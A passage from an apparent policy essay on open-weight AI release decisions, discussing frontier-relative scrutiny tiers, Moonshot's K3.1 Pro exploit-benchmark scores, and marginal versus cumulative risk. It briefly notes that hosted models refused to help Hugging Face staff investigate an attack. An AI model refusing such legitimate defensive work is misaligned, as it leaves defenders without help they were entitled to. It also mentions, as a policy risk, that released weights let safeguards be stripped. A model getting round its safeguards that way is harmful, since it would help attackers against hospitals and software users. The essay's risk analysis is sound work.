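- A model well below it needs only simplified tests and self-regulation by developers and the open-source community.

The developer also sorts the release into one of three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards, so the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, it should restrict or stage access, and in the red zone, it should suspend the release.

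A model's zone depends on where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it would enable them to do, and how well society could withstand the result. The first two factors are less favourable for open weights because the developer cannot exclude anyone, so a hosted model and an open-weight model with the same abilities can end up in different zones. Society's ability to withstand misuse can change over time. For example, an ability to exploit a common software flaw is more dangerous in the month after the flaw is discovered than once nearly everyone has installed the patch.

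The framework is a sensible way to avoid burdening the many small models that pose little danger, but it is harder to apply to a model near the frontier. K3.1 Pro was almost level with Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test, scoring 65.7 percent against 66.4. It was further behind in writing exploits, scoring 74.7 percent on ExploitBench against 83 to 100 percent for three leading closed models. Tse and colleagues do not say how many points separate "level" from "well below". They leave the final decision to overall judgement and accept that developers will reach different conclusions about the same model. They also acknowledge that the continuous monitoring they want for the strongest models would miss every private copy.

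When scrutiny depends on a model's distance from the frontier, a more dangerous model can also get less scrutiny as the frontier advances. Suppose the best closed model scores 60 on a test of dangerous ability, and an open-weight model that scores 65 gets an audit, the most intensive form of scrutiny. A year later the best closed model scores 95, and another open-weight model scores 70. The second open-weight model qualifies for light scrutiny because it is well below the frontier, although it is more dangerous than the first. That makes sense only if society's defences have improved enough in the meantime. A developer would notice this problem if it considered all four factors, but not if it looked only at the distance from the frontier.

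### Small beside what?

Moonshot justified its release with the same kind of comparison. It said that it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" and that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open access would help people check old software that rarely gets a security review.

Most attackers cannot freely use closed frontier models for hacking. *CyberDualEval* found that five of seven closed models refused every request for an exploit. A published model that is slightly less capable but never refuses could therefore help an attacker far more than a more capable one that refuses. For this reason, other open-weight models are usually a better baseline for marginal risk than closed models. The table compares the released K3.1 Pro, which scored 81 percent on Moonshot's in-house test,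 with several alternatives.

| Compared with | Its score | Difference for K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 47.7 points higher |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% | 23.9 points higher |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 4.7 points lower |
| K3.1 Pro without the data cuts | 90.5% | 9.5 points lower |

K3.1 Pro was much better than Moonshot's previous model on this measure but slightly worse than DeepSeek's, which people could also download, so its release added nothing on this measure beyond what DeepSeek's model offered. The data cuts look more worthwhile in this comparison, because without them K3.1 Pro would have been 4.8 points better than DeepSeek's model.

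Each developer can make this argument honestly while the total risk rises quickly. In June, the best open-weight model on ExploitBench was GLM-5.2, which scored 24 percent. K3 raised the best score by 8 points in July, which may have looked modest. GLM-5.3 then scored 54.4 percent and K3.1 Pro 74.7 percent, so by early November people could download a model that scored about 50 points higher than June's best. The first two figures come from UK AISI and CAISI and the other two from Moonshot's comparison, so differences in method may account for part of the rise.

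The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent in July, when their developers were blocking most such work by ordinary users. If the scores are comparable, the weights Moonshot published in November offered nearly the same ability without those blocks. Moonshot still kept to its principle, because the closed models had also improved.

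Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the accumulated rise should change their threshold for release. Developers could do this simply by comparing every new model with a fixed reference, such as the best open-weight model at the start of the year, as well as with its latest rival.

A developer could fairly object that this holds it responsible for what others have done. If Moonshot had cancelled K3.1 Pro, DeepSeek's model would still have been available. Marginal risk is the right measure of whether one release makes matters worse, but the readiness of hospitals and software makers should be judged against the total risk from the models attackers now have. No individual developer has much reason to track that total. A public body such as AISI would be better placed to do so, because it tests many developers' models and has no release of its own to defend.

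### How strict should the conditions be?

*Beyond the Binary* argues that developers should open their models only when credible evidence shows that they can control the risks, and should widen access as that evidence improves. Publication cannot be undone, so a mistake does more harm than a delay. If a developer waits two months for tests that find nothing, its users lose two months of access, whereas publishing a dangerous model too early may harm other people for years. The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that newer models are safe, because they are much more capable than the ones people have already used.

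Shared conditions would also address a weakness in voluntary ones. A company can now publish, with hardly any evaluation, a model that another company would consider too dangerous. Meta released its most advanced open-weight models in 2025 without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework. A careful developer then loses customers and may prevent very little harm.

Critics can reply that strict conditions rely too much on what developers do to their models. Tests cannot prove safety, as Krueger pointed out, so a rule that demands proof would either block every capable model or reward developers for looking careful. A model might pass a strict review because it refused every harmful request, and a week later somebody could publish a version that doesn't refuse them. Tse and colleagues warn that even tests of how long safeguards last can make the safeguards seem stronger than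 they are.

The conditions also have no effect on models from developers that ignore them, whereas defences elsewhere in society work whichever model an attacker uses. A company that makes DNA to order can check each sequence before shipping it, and a patched computer is safe from an exploit for the old flaw. Publishing weights can strengthen some of these defences. For example, Hugging Face's staff used an open-weight model to investigate an attack after hosted models refused to help. Money spent on proving that a model's refusals are hard to remove might protect more people if it were spent on DNA screening and software patches.

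This objection is strong against conditions that depend on refusals, but much weaker against a condition like OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, which assumes that the safeguards will fail and measures what the model could do without them. Such a test cannot prove that a model is safe, but a bad result gives the developer a reason not to release it.

The value of outside defences depends on how quickly they can be ready. Only a limited number of companies need to act to screen DNA orders, but nearly every organisation that uses a computer has to repair its software, and many take months. A strict release condition can give them that time if attackers have no substitute. With DeepSeek's model already available, holding back K3.1 Pro for another two months would probably have protected very few hospitals. The same delay to the first open-weight model at this level could have given hospitals two more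 months to install patches.
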